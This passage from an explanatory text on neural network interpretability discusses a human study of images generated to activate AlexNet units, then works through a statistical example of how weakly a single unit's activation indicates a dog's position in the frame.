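Their study also gives a reason to be cautious about generated pictures. They showed people pictures that a generator had made to activate a unit strongly, and asked whether the pictures had an object in common. At least 80% of viewers saw a common object for only 3.1% of the units in fc6. Even for those units, the object matched the class of the photograph that activated the unit most only 23% of the time, compared with 95% for AlexNet's output units. These pictures came from a different method, which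 searches for whatever activates a unit most, so the figures don't carry over directly to Wehrheim and colleagues' sequences. But they show that generated pictures and photographs can suggest different interpretations of the same unit.

For unit 278, the equivalent measure would be how well its activation identifies dogs in one corner of the frame. Suppose its activation averages half a standard deviation higher when the dog is in the lower right quarter than when it is elsewhere, and is normally distributed around each average. With a threshold halfway between the averages, activation would exceed the threshold for 60% of the dogs in the lower right and 40% of the others. If a quarter of all dogs were in the lower right, only one in three dogs above the threshold would be there. The difference would be real and easy to confirm with enough pictures, but the unit's activation alone would be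 a poor guide to where any particular dog is.
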